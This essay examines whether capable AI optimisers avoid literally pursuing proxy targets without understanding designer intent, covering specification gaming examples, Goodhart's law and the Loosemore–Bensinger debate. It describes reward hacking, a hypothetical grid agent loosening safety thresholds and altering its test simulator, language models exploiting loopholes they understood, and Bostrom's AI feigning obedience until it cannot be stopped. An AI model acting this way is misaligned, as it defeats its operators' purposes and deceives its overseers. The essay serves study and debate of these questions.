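# Can a capable optimiser avoid literal proxy targets without understanding intent?

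## Proxies, optimisers and what "understanding intent" can mean

In artificial intelligence, a proxy objective is a measurable target that designers give a system, or train it on, in place of what they want. Examples include game scores, the number of software tests passed and the approval of human raters. The true objective is what the designers want, whether or not anyone has written it down. Proxies are useful because they usually move with the true objective, but sometimes a system pursues a proxy literally, raising it in a way that sacrifices the true objective. AI safety researchers disagree about what would keep a very capable system from doing this, and in particular about whether the system would have to understand what its designers meant.

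### Literal pursuit in practice

The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. In 2016 the AI company OpenAI was training agents on it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, not by progressing round it. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the researchers assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and repeatedly knocked over the same three targets, timing each pass for the moment they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but on average it scored 20 percent more than human players.

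The agent controlling the boat did not understand what a race was. Its training rewarded points, and nothing in it marked the finishing line as more important than a target in a lagoon. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, suggests that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or if there had been no lagoon. It would then have looked like a competent racer without understanding racing any better.

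Designers often can't simply reward the outcome they want, as OpenAI might have done by rewarding finishing. In the dungeon game NetHack, the aim is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. This happens so rarely that a learning program would learn nothing from a reward for it alone. Researchers therefore reward the game score, which goes up with monsters killed, gold collected and levels descended. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents camped on the early levels and killed monsters there. Dharna and colleagues write that the agents "did not know that this behavior was undesirable".

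Observed behaviour that scores well on the stated target but defeats its purpose is called specification gaming, or, by many authors, reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. Behaviour can be surprising without being specification gaming. Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo against Lee Sedol astonished experts, but it helped to win the game, which was what DeepMind wanted. Whether behaviour counts as gaming depends on what the designers wanted, which neither the behaviour nor the score shows. Designers who use a video game only to find out how well a learning algorithm can raise a score have no reason to mind a boat that circles to raise its score.

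### Goodhart's law and optimisers

Economists met the same problem earlier. In 1975, Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once it is put under pressure for purposes of control. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) applies this to prediction models such as credit scores. After a lender fits a model to honest historical data and publishes it, later applicants adjust the inputs it uses, especially the most heavily weighted ones, and its predictions become less accurate.

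The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later, through Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern. It is too strong. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) describes cases in which the goal keeps rising however far someone pushes up the proxy. Goodhart's law is therefore best read as a tendency for a measure to stop tracking what it measured once somebody optimises it.

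A proxy can fail to track its goal in more than one way. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) starts with the simplest, in which the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Choosing the options with the highest proxy values partly selects for noise, so the goal ends up lower than the proxy indicated, although it may still be higher than before. The boat fits another category better. High scores and finished races presumably went together among human players, but the agent's search reached a region of play where they did not. In a further category, the actor changes the measure directly without changing what it measures, as when a teacher raises pupils' grades by altering them.

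All of this depends on how strongly the proxy is optimised. An optimiser is a system that searches possible actions or plans for those that score highest on some objective. Optimisation pressure is how far that search moves the choice of action away from a starting distribution towards high scores. The starting point is often a base distribution, the spread of actions that a trusted or ordinary actor would take. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) includes such a reference in its definition of reward hacking, in which a proxy goes wrong when pursuing it takes the system outside a given distribution of behaviour.

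*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines optimisers more strictly. A system counts only if it does the searching internally and contains an explicit representation of the objective. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it is not an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching. The CoastRunners agent may not be one either. The learning algorithm that produced it searched for high scores, but the agent's circling does not show whether the agent itself searched for anything while it steered. Training can therefore produce literal pursuit of a proxy even if the trained system makes no plans.

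Training can also produce a system that pursues something other than the proxy. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. After training, it heads for red objects. This is also a failure, but it differs from the boat's because the agent has the wrong target, whereas the boat hit the target it had.

### Why capability matters

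A boat going in circles harms nobody, but the stakes are higher for systems that act at scale, carrying out long plans in the real world that affect many people and institutions. Suppose an electricity company puts an agent in charge of maintaining its grid and scores it on recorded outages. When a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, the sensor triggers a protective shutdown and the company's system logs an outage. The agent can reduce the count by repairing equipment or by loosening the thresholds so that the sensors no longer react. Both improve the score, but loosening the thresholds leaves the faults in place and removes the protection against a large blackout. This scenario adapts one from *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), in which the agent maintains the grid's software and also alters the simulator that the company uses to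 test it.

Marklund and colleagues note that a weak agent acting at random in the same job may cause a few hiccups, but would need considerable competence even to get a change to the software accepted. A somewhat better agent might learn only the ordinary repair routines. Outages would then fall for the right reason, and the company might conclude too soon that its score was sound. The agent may be behaving as intended only because it cannot find the loophole. Krakovna and colleagues observe that in reinforcement learning generally, when the target is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm misses it and stays closer to what the designers had in mind.

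Designers can close a loophole once they have seen it, though this may not help for long. In one case that Dharna and colleagues collected, agents playing StarCraft II earned reward for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that grew back. The agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again. After the researchers patched this, the agents found a way to break the simulator. Marklund and colleagues prove that patching cannot keep up with sufficiently capable agents, under assumptions that need a careful look.

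Capability also has an opposing effect. The skill in planning and prediction that lets an agent discover it could loosen the thresholds should also help it work out that the company would be appalled. Much of the disagreement is about what, if anything, follows from that.

### Three senses of "understanding"

Intent here means what the designers or users meant by a target or instruction, which is narrower than their values as a whole. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, distinguishes between what a person instructs, what they intend, what their behaviour shows they prefer, what they would prefer if rational and informed, and what is good for them. The electricity company's instruction is to reduce the outage count, and its intention is to keep the power on. An intention can itself be misinformed or harmful, so a system that follows intent faithfully may still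 do damage. This is a different problem from literal pursuit.

People who say that a system "understands" what its designers meant may mean only that it has access to information about their intent. For example, the grid agent's files may include an email in which an engineer explains that the outage count is meant to track reliable supply. The agent may never open the email, or may process it without connecting it to the thresholds.

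A stronger claim is that the system has an intent model, an internal representation of what its designers or users meant. The natural evidence for one is the ability to predict what they would object to. If someone describes both ways of lowering the count and the agent can tell which one the company would object to, and can do the same for tricks nobody has mentioned to it, then it has an intent model. Such models can vary greatly in quality. Melanie Mitchell's 2022 Quanta Magazine column, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, describes DWIM ("Do What I Mean"), a command on an old Lisp computer that a user could type after an error to have the machine guess the intended command. It worked surprisingly often, with a very small model of a very small part of what people mean. At the other end, Gabriel suggests that really grasping the intention behind instructions may take a complete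 model of human language and interaction, including the institutions and practices that give words their implied meaning.

The strongest claim is that intent governs the system, meaning that its choices depend on its model of intent and change when the modelled intent changes. A test would keep the score fixed and vary what the company means. Suppose the engineers tell the agent that the old thresholds are far too tight and trip on harmless fluctuations, and that they would like them loosened. An agent governed by intent would loosen the thresholds only after this message, whereas one that optimises only the count would loosen them either way. The agent must also use its model of the company's wishes to do what the company means, because an agent that consulted it only to learn which tampering to hide would also behave differently when those wishes changed.

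People can understand what someone intends without acting on it, because working out what someone wants is a separate step from deciding whether to comply. During the Russian revolution of 1917, officers ordered a Cossack cavalry formation to block a march of mill-workers. The horsemen formed the blockade, then sat still while the marchers ducked under the horses. The cavalry "knew exactly what their officers meant", according to *Loopholes: A window into value alignment and the communication of meaning* (2025). *Loopholes* (Bridgers, Glassman and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the same project, gives a domestic example in which a father tells his daughter to put the tablet down, and she puts it down on the table and keeps playing.

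Bridgers and colleagues added in 2021 that machines did not wilfully misunderstand goals any more than a bridge is lazy when it falls down. That fairly describes the boat, which had no model of intent to disregard, but it no longer describes every machine. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) found language models that correctly predicted what a user meant and still exploited the loophole.

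### Sufficiency and necessity

Once these senses are separated, the question divides in two. The first part, sufficiency, is whether capability is enough to prevent literal pursuit. An argument that it is needs two links: that capability brings understanding, and that understanding brings avoidance. Mitchell's doubt that a machine could surpass people at every cognitive task and still lack common sense supports the first link. The Cossacks are a counterexample to the second, at least if understanding means having an intent model. If understanding means being governed by intent, the second link is close to true by definition, provided the model is accurate. But the first link then becomes a much stronger claim, that capability changes what a system acts on as well as what it can predict. An argument that uses the weaker sense in one link and the stronger sense in the other does not establish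 sufficiency.

The necessity question is whether a system can avoid pursuing a proxy literally without understanding the intent behind it. One of OpenAI's suggested remedies for the boat was to train the agent to imitate human players. Nearly all people who play CoastRunners try to finish the course, so a good imitator would finish it too, and it would need no more understanding of a race than the original agent had. LaCroix argues in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment. The imitating boat does not refute this, since robust alignment with human values requires much more than finishing a course.

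Answering one of these questions does not answer the other. The Cossacks show that someone can know what was meant and still follow the letter of an order, but we can't infer from them whether a system without such knowledge could be made safe in some other way. Nor can we predict how a system that understood the intent would behave from the imitating boat, which avoids the loophole without that understanding. Someone could consistently hold that understanding is both unnecessary and insufficient, or that it is the only thing that works but capable systems will not acquire it by default.

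The two questions overlap if every sufficiently capable system develops an intent model, because there would then be no capable optimisers without one. The remaining question would be whether a system can have an intent model, not be governed by it, and still avoid pursuing the proxy literally. The grid agent, for example, may know what the company wants. If that knowledge doesn't affect its choices, something else has to keep it repairing equipment, such as a lock on the threshold settings or a limit on how far it may depart from what ordinary maintenance crews do.

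## The argument that a competent system would not be literal-minded

When they first hear about literal pursuit, many people object that an agent clever enough to run a power grid should also be clever enough to know that nobody wanted the safety thresholds loosened. Some researchers have turned this reaction into an argument for sufficiency. They hold that no machine could do great harm by taking its target literally, because the competence that made it dangerous would also keep it from taking the target literally.

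At its strongest, the argument has three premises:

1. Acting at scale requires a good model of people and language. Nobody can run a company or get a law passed without predicting how others will react and what they mean by what they write.
2. A model that good includes what the designers meant. Designers are people too, and the skill that tells a system what a supplier means by "soon" should also tell it what an engineer means by "fewer outages".
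3. A system that used this understanding everywhere except on its own goal would be incoherent.

If all three premises are true, a system that can act at scale will not pursue its proxy literally. The premises about people and designers show only that the system will have a model of intent, so the argument needs the premise about coherence to show that intent will govern the system.

### Loosemore's maverick nanny

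Loosemore (2014) defended the argument most fully, in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. The nanny comes from a New Yorker article by Gary Marcus, which warned that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everybody on an intravenous dopamine drip. In a similar scenario by Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a superintelligence finds it easier to rewire people so that they are happiest sitting in jars than to build them a utopia. Loosemore replies that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed the jars, and he finds it odd to call a machine superintelligent if it proposed the same thing.

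Loosemore was continuing an older dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, had imagined a powerful AI whose goal was defined by a neural network trained to recognise smiling faces, and suggested it might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected in 2006 that this AI would be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a smiling human face.

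Loosemore thinks these scenarios all assume one kind of design, which he calls Canonical Logical AI. Its symbols have clear meanings, and fixed rules combine them into statements about the world. Its goals are statements of the same kind. A utility function assigns a number to every possible state of the world, and the system tries to make that number as high as possible. He says that people who imagine such systems also give them, usually without noticing, a "doctrine of logical infallibility". When the system meets evidence that one of its conclusions is unsound, it cannot consider that its own reasoning went wrong. It may well attach probabilities to its beliefs, but once it has concluded that the drip is the way to make people happy, nothing in the context can make it reconsider.

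Loosemore argues that no superintelligent machine could accept this doctrine, because it would know too much about its own limits. It would know that many of its abstract concepts have no sharp boundaries, that new information can overturn old conclusions, and that it must cut its searches short for lack of time, so a conclusion can depend on where a search happened to stop. Suppose the programmers remind the nanny of this and tell it that the dopamine plan is the sort of error a fallible reasoner makes. Loosemore says the scenario makes sense only if the machine replies "I don't care", which he regards as a contradiction at the centre of its design.

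Loosemore proposes a different design, "swarm relaxation", in which very many simple elements adjust until they satisfy as many of the weak constraints between them as possible. The system may violate a weak constraint if enough others conflict with it. Someone reading bad handwriting does something similar, using the shapes of the letters, the neighbouring words and the topic to find the reading that fits best overall. He would have the system's motivation work the same way as its thinking. No single sentence or formula would contain the goal, so no single mistake in writing it down could ruin the whole system. A plan to drug humanity would clash with thousands of constraints at once, including everything the system had learned about happiness and consent, and the protests of the people concerned.

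Loosemore adds that nobody has built a logical AI that works at the human level, whereas about seven billion people already exist as examples of swarm relaxation intelligence. This is a reasonable ground for taking the design seriously, but it is weaker evidence that the design prevents literal pursuit of proxy targets, because people sometimes do that too, as when a teacher raises grades by altering them.

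### Checking with the programmers

The obvious safeguard is to have the machine check its plans with its programmers. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but he warned that an AI told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might do best by rewiring their brains. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the essay, Loosemore asks why a machine that must consult the programmers before acting would rewire their brains without first asking permission. He thinks Yudkowsky has assumed, without saying so, that efficiency overrides every other instruction. He argues that designers could easily make efficiency a "second-class goal", and that the machine would then not go berserk.

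Loosemore and Yudkowsky are describing different machines. Loosemore is right if the system must get the programmers' approval for every plan before acting on it, because they would refuse a plan to rewire them. But if the system tries to increase approval, rewiring the programmers is the option that scores highest, and Yudkowsky's result follows without a special rule about efficiency. Which of these the system does depends on how the designers built the check, and making the system more intelligent would not change that.

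Loosemore nevertheless ends with a claim about intelligence, predicting that even a badly designed logical AI would discover the contradiction in itself and rewrite itself as a swarm relaxation system, with the checking code in as secure a place as possible. This is the paper's boldest and least supported step. A system that chooses actions by their expected utility would choose changes to its own code the same way, and Loosemore gives no reason why becoming more sensitive to the programmers' protests would score well on a utility function that counts dopamine.

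### What Loosemore says he did not argue

Loosemore objects to a hypothetical machine whose inventors define it as smart enough to outwit the whole human race but dim enough to think it is making people happy while every one of them tells it to stop. He asks why anyone would expect a machine that fails this test of subtlety so badly to pass every other one, including those it must pass to avoid being switched off. Critics often summarise his view as the slogan that a machine too stupid to understand that its makers told it to be friendly is too stupid to be dangerous. Loosemore has replied that he "did not advocate the (very different) line of argument" in this slogan.

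Loosemore argues that such a large flaw in a system's reasoning should affect the rest of its thinking too. This claim differs from the slogan, which is easy to refute because a machine could misread one instruction and still be dangerous, just as a brilliant general can misread an order.

Other critics accused Loosemore of winning by definition, by refusing to call any badly behaved system superintelligent. He replied that if somebody reports that a sea slug bit off a swimmer's leg, it is not a verbal trick to object that sea slugs' mouths are too soft to go through bone. He thinks it is equally absurd to suppose that a superintelligence "can live with Grade A contradictions at the heart of its reasoning". This is a fair defence against the charge, but he still has to show that there is a contradiction. A machine that believes, against all the evidence, that the drip is what its makers meant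 is badly confused, but it is much less clear what is contradictory about a machine that has no such belief and is simply raising the number it was built to raise.

### Pinker's version

The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar argument for a wider audience. In an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, published in Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*, he calls such scenarios "self-refuting". He thinks they require people who are able to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and an AI that can work out how to rewire brains but misunderstands a simple request. Pinker argues that intelligence includes working out what a speaker intends and choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals, and that only a robot in a television comedy would respond to "Grab the waiter" by lifting the man over its head.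 In a passage in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he says that a system obsessed with paper clips and oblivious to everything else would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would build it and put it in charge.

The remark about society is a separate argument, more about the builders than the machine. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker supports it with the record of industrial safety. Death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, largely because governments and engineers learned from accidents and changed their rules and designs. This is a good reason to expect people to catch many failures. It gives less reason to expect them to catch a system that passes its tests because it cannot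 yet find the loophole, the case that worried Marklund and colleagues.

Pinker's argument about the machine is hard to reconcile with the rest of his article. To show that AI would have no urge to dominate us, he argues that goals are separate from intelligence: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." If so, a smart AI need not want to do what its designers meant. He describes an AI that keeps the water behind a dam at the right level by flooding a town, "not caring about the people who drowned". That AI could understand that its designers didn't want the town flooded and still flood it.

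Pinker could answer that a truly intelligent system would balance the water level against the lives of people in the town. But a system can only balance goals it has. If nothing in the dam controller gives weight to those lives, it has no conflict to resolve, however good it is at resolving conflicts.

### Mitchell's version

Melanie Mitchell has raised an objection that fits the title of an earlier essay by Loosemore, *The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence*. In a 2021 debate with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, she considered a general-purpose AI that burned up all the energy in the universe to carry out some simple task. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a commentary on the debate, she said that such a machine would lack common sense that even humans have, so it would be a mistake to call its intelligence superhuman.

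The commentary suggests that the two speakers meant different things by "intelligent". Russell meant the capacity to steer the future towards a wide range of goals, and Mitchell meant something closer to being helpful. Mitchell's meaning may be closer to ordinary English, but whether a machine is dangerous does not depend on the definition. Even if a machine that burns up the universe does not deserve to be called intelligent, people still need to know whether anyone could build it. The same objection applies to Pinker's "artificially stupid".

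In her column for Quanta Magazine, Mitchell also doubts that anyone could build a finished intelligence and then insert a goal into it. She sees human intelligence as bound up with people's goals, sense of self and social surroundings, and knows of nothing in psychology or neuroscience to suggest that it could exist apart from them. She thinks a generally intelligent AI would more likely develop its goals through its own social and cultural upbringing.

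Mitchell's argument is a serious challenge to scenarios in which a programmer types "maximise paper clips" into a waiting superintelligence, but it does not show that a competent system will do what its designers meant. Children also get their goals from their upbringing, and many of them grow up wanting things their parents never intended. Even if Mitchell is right about where goals come from, a system could be hard to direct because it has goals of its own.

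The general view still has supporters. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), citing Loosemore, repeats that reducing happiness to a count of smileys is hardly a sign of intelligence. It then grants that poorly specified values are a real problem in AI. Without further argument, the intuition does not establish much more than this.

### The argument from delegation

Another argument for the view starts from the nature of long plans and needs no definition of intelligence. An agent whose final objective is to produce paper clips might set out to open a factory. It will have to divide the work into parts, such as getting planning approval, keeping the wire supplier happy and making sure staff know the safety rules. It may hand some of these to other programs or to people, with only a short instruction for each.

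Each of these subgoals has a literal reading that would wreck the plan. The agent could get approval from a clerk who has no authority to give it, and have to stop when the council noticed. It could keep the supplier happy by sending the sales manager hampers while leaving the invoices unpaid. The staff could recite the safety rules perfectly but ignore them. If a plan has 100 such steps, and each has a 5 percent chance of ruining the plan through a literal reading, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent.

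That sum assumes that the errors are independent and that the agent cannot correct them, though real agents often can. But to repair the damage done by reading a subgoal literally, the agent needs a sensible reading of it. For example, it can't notice that the staff know the rules in the wrong way unless it knows what the rules are for. So the argument is right that a system that reliably completes long plans among people must be good at working out the purpose behind a loosely worded request.

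It also gives some force to Loosemore's question about the other tests. An agent that dealt sensibly with suppliers, councils and staff would have shown thousands of times that it could recognise the purpose behind what people say. It would be strange for such an agent to interpret only its most important instruction literally.

### Which systems need a model of people

The first premise is false as a claim about competence in general. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) notes that AI systems can already beat any human at chess, Go and shogi. A Go program needs the rules and a way to judge positions, but it needs no information about its designers or what they wanted. An accurate weather forecasting program needs a good model of the atmosphere, which has no intentions. Pinker himself says that different problems need different kinds of knowledge.

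These systems do not act at scale, though. The Go program puts stones on a board, and a forecast affects millions of people only because they read it and decide what to do. Running a business is different, because customers, staff and regulators respond to what the business does and to what they think it will do next. Persuading officials is an even clearer case, since the aim is to change what they believe and want. The premise is plausible for work of this kind. It might still fail for a system that had large effects by purely technical means, such as designing materials or machines for others to build, and some safety proposals aim for systems that are useful without any model of people.

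A system may also need a model of people without needing a model of what its designers meant. A retailer's program can predict that umbrella sales will rise when it rains without representing anyone's wish to stay dry. It treats shoppers, like the rain, as part of the environment. The grid agent could likewise learn that engineers cut its permissions after certain kinds of change, and plan around those cuts as it plans around storms, without representing what the engineers were trying to achieve.

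Such shallow models tend to fail in new situations. If the agent has to predict how the engineers will react to a trick that nobody has tried before, their past reactions are little help by themselves. The best guide is an idea of what the engineers care about and why they chose the outage count. An agent that must deal with its designers in many unfamiliar situations will therefore probably come to represent their intent, if only because doing so improves its predictions. It has no such reason if the designers are distant or unknown, or never interfere. A trading program, for example, may need an excellent model of other traders but no model of the people who wrote it.

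There is direct evidence for language models. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a project that uses science fiction to improve robot behaviour, gave them paper-clip dilemmas. In one, a superintelligent AI with robot bodies has to make as many paper clips as possible, and it can either take over the world economy or use a reasonable amount of resources. The researchers worded the questions to push the models towards the bad answer, and even claimed that humanity's survival depended on it. The models never gave the bad answer, with or without a written list of principles to follow. *SciFi-Benchmark* concludes that current models "do not trivially misinterpret human directives".

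The test used only a handful of hand-written questions, but the result supports the second premise, that a system with a good command of language will usually know what people meant. The result does not count against the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, though the researchers suggest it may. The models were choosing between descriptions of actions, and picking the answer people would approve of requires only knowing what they approve of. The test did not measure what a model would do over weeks of work that rewarded it for every extra paper clip.

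### From subgoals to the final objective

The argument now depends on the premise of coherence. One defence of that premise is that minds are uniform, so skill at reading intentions in one place implies skill at it everywhere. Mitchell's own June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, *Jagged Intelligence*, counts against this. It observes that in people one skill often predicts similar skills, while in today's AI systems it does not. These systems can answer a question perfectly and then fail when the same question is reworded. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* concludes that a bizarre error does not by itself show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. If so, pointing out that a blind spot would be absurd is not enough to rule out a brilliant machine that has it.

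A defender of the premise can give up this general claim and rely on delegation, where the pressure to read sensibly is strong. But that pressure comes from the agent's final objective. The paper-clip agent has a reason to read the subgoal "keep the supplier happy" sensibly because an unpaid supplier stops delivering wire, and without wire there are no paper clips. The agent has no further goal that would make a literal reading of its final objective a mistake in the same way. If that objective is the number of paper clips, a plan that sacrifices everything else for more paper clips does not fail at anything the agent is trying to do. The delegation argument shows that the agent can, and even must, read for purpose, but it does not show that the agent will look for a purpose behind its own final objective.

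Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have tried to close this gap by appealing to reflection. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, reports their argument that a paper-clip catastrophe requires a machine with only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. They argue that a superintelligence could also reason about goals and ethics, which would be enough to avert disaster. Häggström agrees that a superintelligent system would think hard about its instrumental goals, because choosing them well helps it achieve its final goal. But the ability to think about a final goal does not determine what standard the system will judge it by. The standard it already has is that goal, so reflection may not lead it to revise the goal.

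Hibbard's objection to the smiley faces has the same problem. The AI in that story could have an excellent model of the world that easily distinguishes faces from smileys, and a separate, crude face detector whose output it tries to raise. The AI would know that the tiny smileys were not people, but the detector would still count them as faces.

Loosemore's best answer is that a capable mind would not have such a detachable part. In a swarm relaxation system, the final objective has no special status and is not stored separately. It is spread over the same constraints that the system uses to interpret a supplier's email, so the system can't be sensible about one and not the other. Loosemore has also argued that machines with the rigid planners his opponents imagine would produce incoherent plans throughout their development, and so would never learn enough about the world to outsmart anyone.

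The point about development is strong against a machine that plans badly in general, but it does not apply to one that interprets every subgoal well and is literal only about its final objective. By that system's own measure, such literalness is not a failure, so it would not hold back the system's learning. To exclude this machine, Loosemore has to claim that capable systems will have no separate objective. That may be true of people, and designers might be able to make it true of machines, but it depends on how a system is built, and competence alone does not guarantee it. Rob Bensinger's well-known reply to Loosemore, that a machine can understand a wish perfectly and not care about it, addresses this gap.

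Even if a system does not store its goal separately, its constraints must affect its actions as well as its beliefs. Otherwise, it could conclude from the engineers' protests that they dislike a plan, yet have no reason to drop the plan. Language models are neural networks, so they are closer to Loosemore's design than to the logical machines he criticised, although they do not work by relaxing constraints and their training optimises explicit scores. Yet the models that Choi and colleagues tested exploited loopholes they understood.

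## The argument that a system can understand and pursue the proxy anyway

Bensinger's reply to Loosemore builds on an older thought experiment about a machine that knows nothing about its user at all.

### A device with no model of the wisher

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump. It contains a time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs, so people experience only the histories without a reset. Its owner can also set a different reset probability for each outcome. If heads leads to a reset 99 percent of the time and tails only 1 percent, a fair coin will come up tails with odds of 99 to 1. The pump isn't conscious and doesn't take instructions in English.

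In the story, the owner is in a wheelchair outside a burning building while their elderly mother is inside. The owner shows the pump her photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body a long way, which scores very well. The pump also has a Regret Button, and it automatically makes futures in which the owner presses the button extremely unlikely. A burning beam falls and crushes the owner before they can reach it. Penalising presses favours futures in which the owner is dead as much as those in which the owner is content, because the button goes unpressed in both. Loosemore's proposal to have a machine check with its programmers had the same weakness if the machine was trying to raise their approval.

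Yudkowsky then tries to repair the wish. If the owner rules out explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The owner also cares about her health and state of mind, and would rather the family dog did not die fetching a fireman. Each patch rules out one more route to the goal, and there are too many to list. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

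The story exaggerates how easily a crude wish goes wrong. The pump in effect multiplies the ordinary probability of each outcome by the chance that time does not reset. Suppose firefighters would carry the mother out in one case in ten, and the gas main would explode and throw her clear in one case in ten million. Without the pump, the rescue is a million times as likely as the explosion. If the chance of avoiding a reset is proportional to distance, and the explosion throws her ten times as far as the firefighters carry her, the rescue is still 100,000 times as likely. The explosion becomes more likely only if the owner's settings favour the extra distance by a factor of more than a million. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore applies to a device that very strongly favours higher scores, and one that favours them less strongly might be safe with the same wish.

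In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky says that some readers misrepresent the story by taking it as a prediction that AI would be unable to understand human wishes. The pump is not an AI, and the story is about the complexity of the values a powerful system would need to have, not what it could predict. The story therefore doesn't refute Loosemore, who could agree that the pump is dangerous and add that it could never run a company. Answering him requires an argument that the result would be the same if the device understood its owner perfectly.

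### Knowing without caring

Bensinger, also of MIRI, made that argument in 2013 under the slogan that the genie knows but doesn't care. He says a superintelligence will have an accurate picture of human values, but that does not put those values into its utility function. He opens his argument with a mock proof that there is no problem. Somebody asks a superintelligence to fulfil their values and ends up in a heap of ashes. According to the proof, this could not have happened, because a superintelligence would be smart enough to understand the wish and powerful enough to grant it, and nobody built it to hate people. The proof overlooks the possibility that the machine understands the wish but is indifferent to it.

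Bensinger argues that telling a machine to become friendly, and leaving it to work out what that involves, would fail because its understanding would come too late. In his scenario, programmers write a "seed" program, much simpler than a superintelligence, that improves itself until it becomes one. When they write the seed, neither they nor it understands human values well. They could include an instruction to drop its original goals and become friendly once it is clever enough, but the seed could not interpret the word "friendly", so the programmers would have to supply criteria for it. The mature system would then pursue those criteria, including the mistakes in them. It could work out that its makers would have written something else had they known better, but knowing this would not change its goal.

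The programmers might instead try to make the seed care about their true intentions. Bensinger accepts that this would work if they got it exactly right, but he says anyone who found the code for it would have solved the original problem rather than avoided it. He also doubts that it would be easier than programming in good values directly. The meaning of human sentences may be as untidy as human values, and a system that understands a command can still carry it out in many different ways.

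In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of failure "perverse instantiation". An AI does what its makers asked, but the easiest way to do it is one they never foresaw and would hate. An AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses their facial muscles. If its makers change the goal to happiness, it puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, includes the objection that such a clever machine would know what people meant. Bostrom answers that it would know, but its goal would still be the smiles. He adds that it would care what its programmers meant only as a means to its own ends. For example, it might study what they wanted so it could appear obedient until they could no longer stop it.

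### Correcting a belief and correcting a goal

Bensinger and Bostrom's case depends on a difference between two kinds of mistake. In the simplest model of an optimiser, the system has a fixed score for every possible result and chooses the action with the highest expected score:

Expected score of action a = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

P(s | a) is how likely the system thinks each possible result s is if it takes action a, and U(s) is the score of that result. Learning something changes P but not U, because U is not a claim about the world that evidence could count against.

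Suppose the grid agent expects 40 recorded outages next year if it repairs equipment and 5 if it loosens the safety thresholds. It then reads the engineer's email and realises that the company would be appalled if it loosened the thresholds. This matters to the agent if the company might discover the change and reverse it, which would raise the count to 100. If the probability of discovery is p, loosening the thresholds gives an expected count of 5(1 − p) + 100p, which is below 40 as long as p is less than about 37 percent. The email can therefore change what the agent does only by changing its estimate of the risk. If the agent finds a way to loosen the thresholds that nobody will notice, it has no reason to hold back, however well it understands the company.

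The agent has a reason to correct its false beliefs. If it wrongly thinks that replacing a cable will prevent ten outages, it will waste effort that could have lowered the count. Its goal is mistaken in a different sense, because the count is a poor stand-in for what the company wanted. The agent might agree with this completely, but it would still judge any new goal by the count. If it adopted the goal of keeping the power on, it would choose the repairs and record 40 outages when it could have recorded 5, so by its present standard the change would be an error.

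People are in a similar position with respect to evolution. Sex is pleasurable because it led our ancestors to reproduce, but people who learn this do not usually give up contraception. The comparison is loose, since natural selection doesn't intend anything, but it shows that someone can learn what a desire is for and keep the desire without adopting its purpose.

### Whether a capable mind would revise its goal

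People revise their goals, though, and one might expect a more intelligent mind to be better at it. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that warnings about paper-clip machines rely on two senses of "intelligence". The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control assumes general intelligence like ours, but greater. The orthogonality thesis, that it could have almost any goal, assumes only instrumental intelligence. If the two claims are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion that superintelligence threatens humanity does not follow from them.

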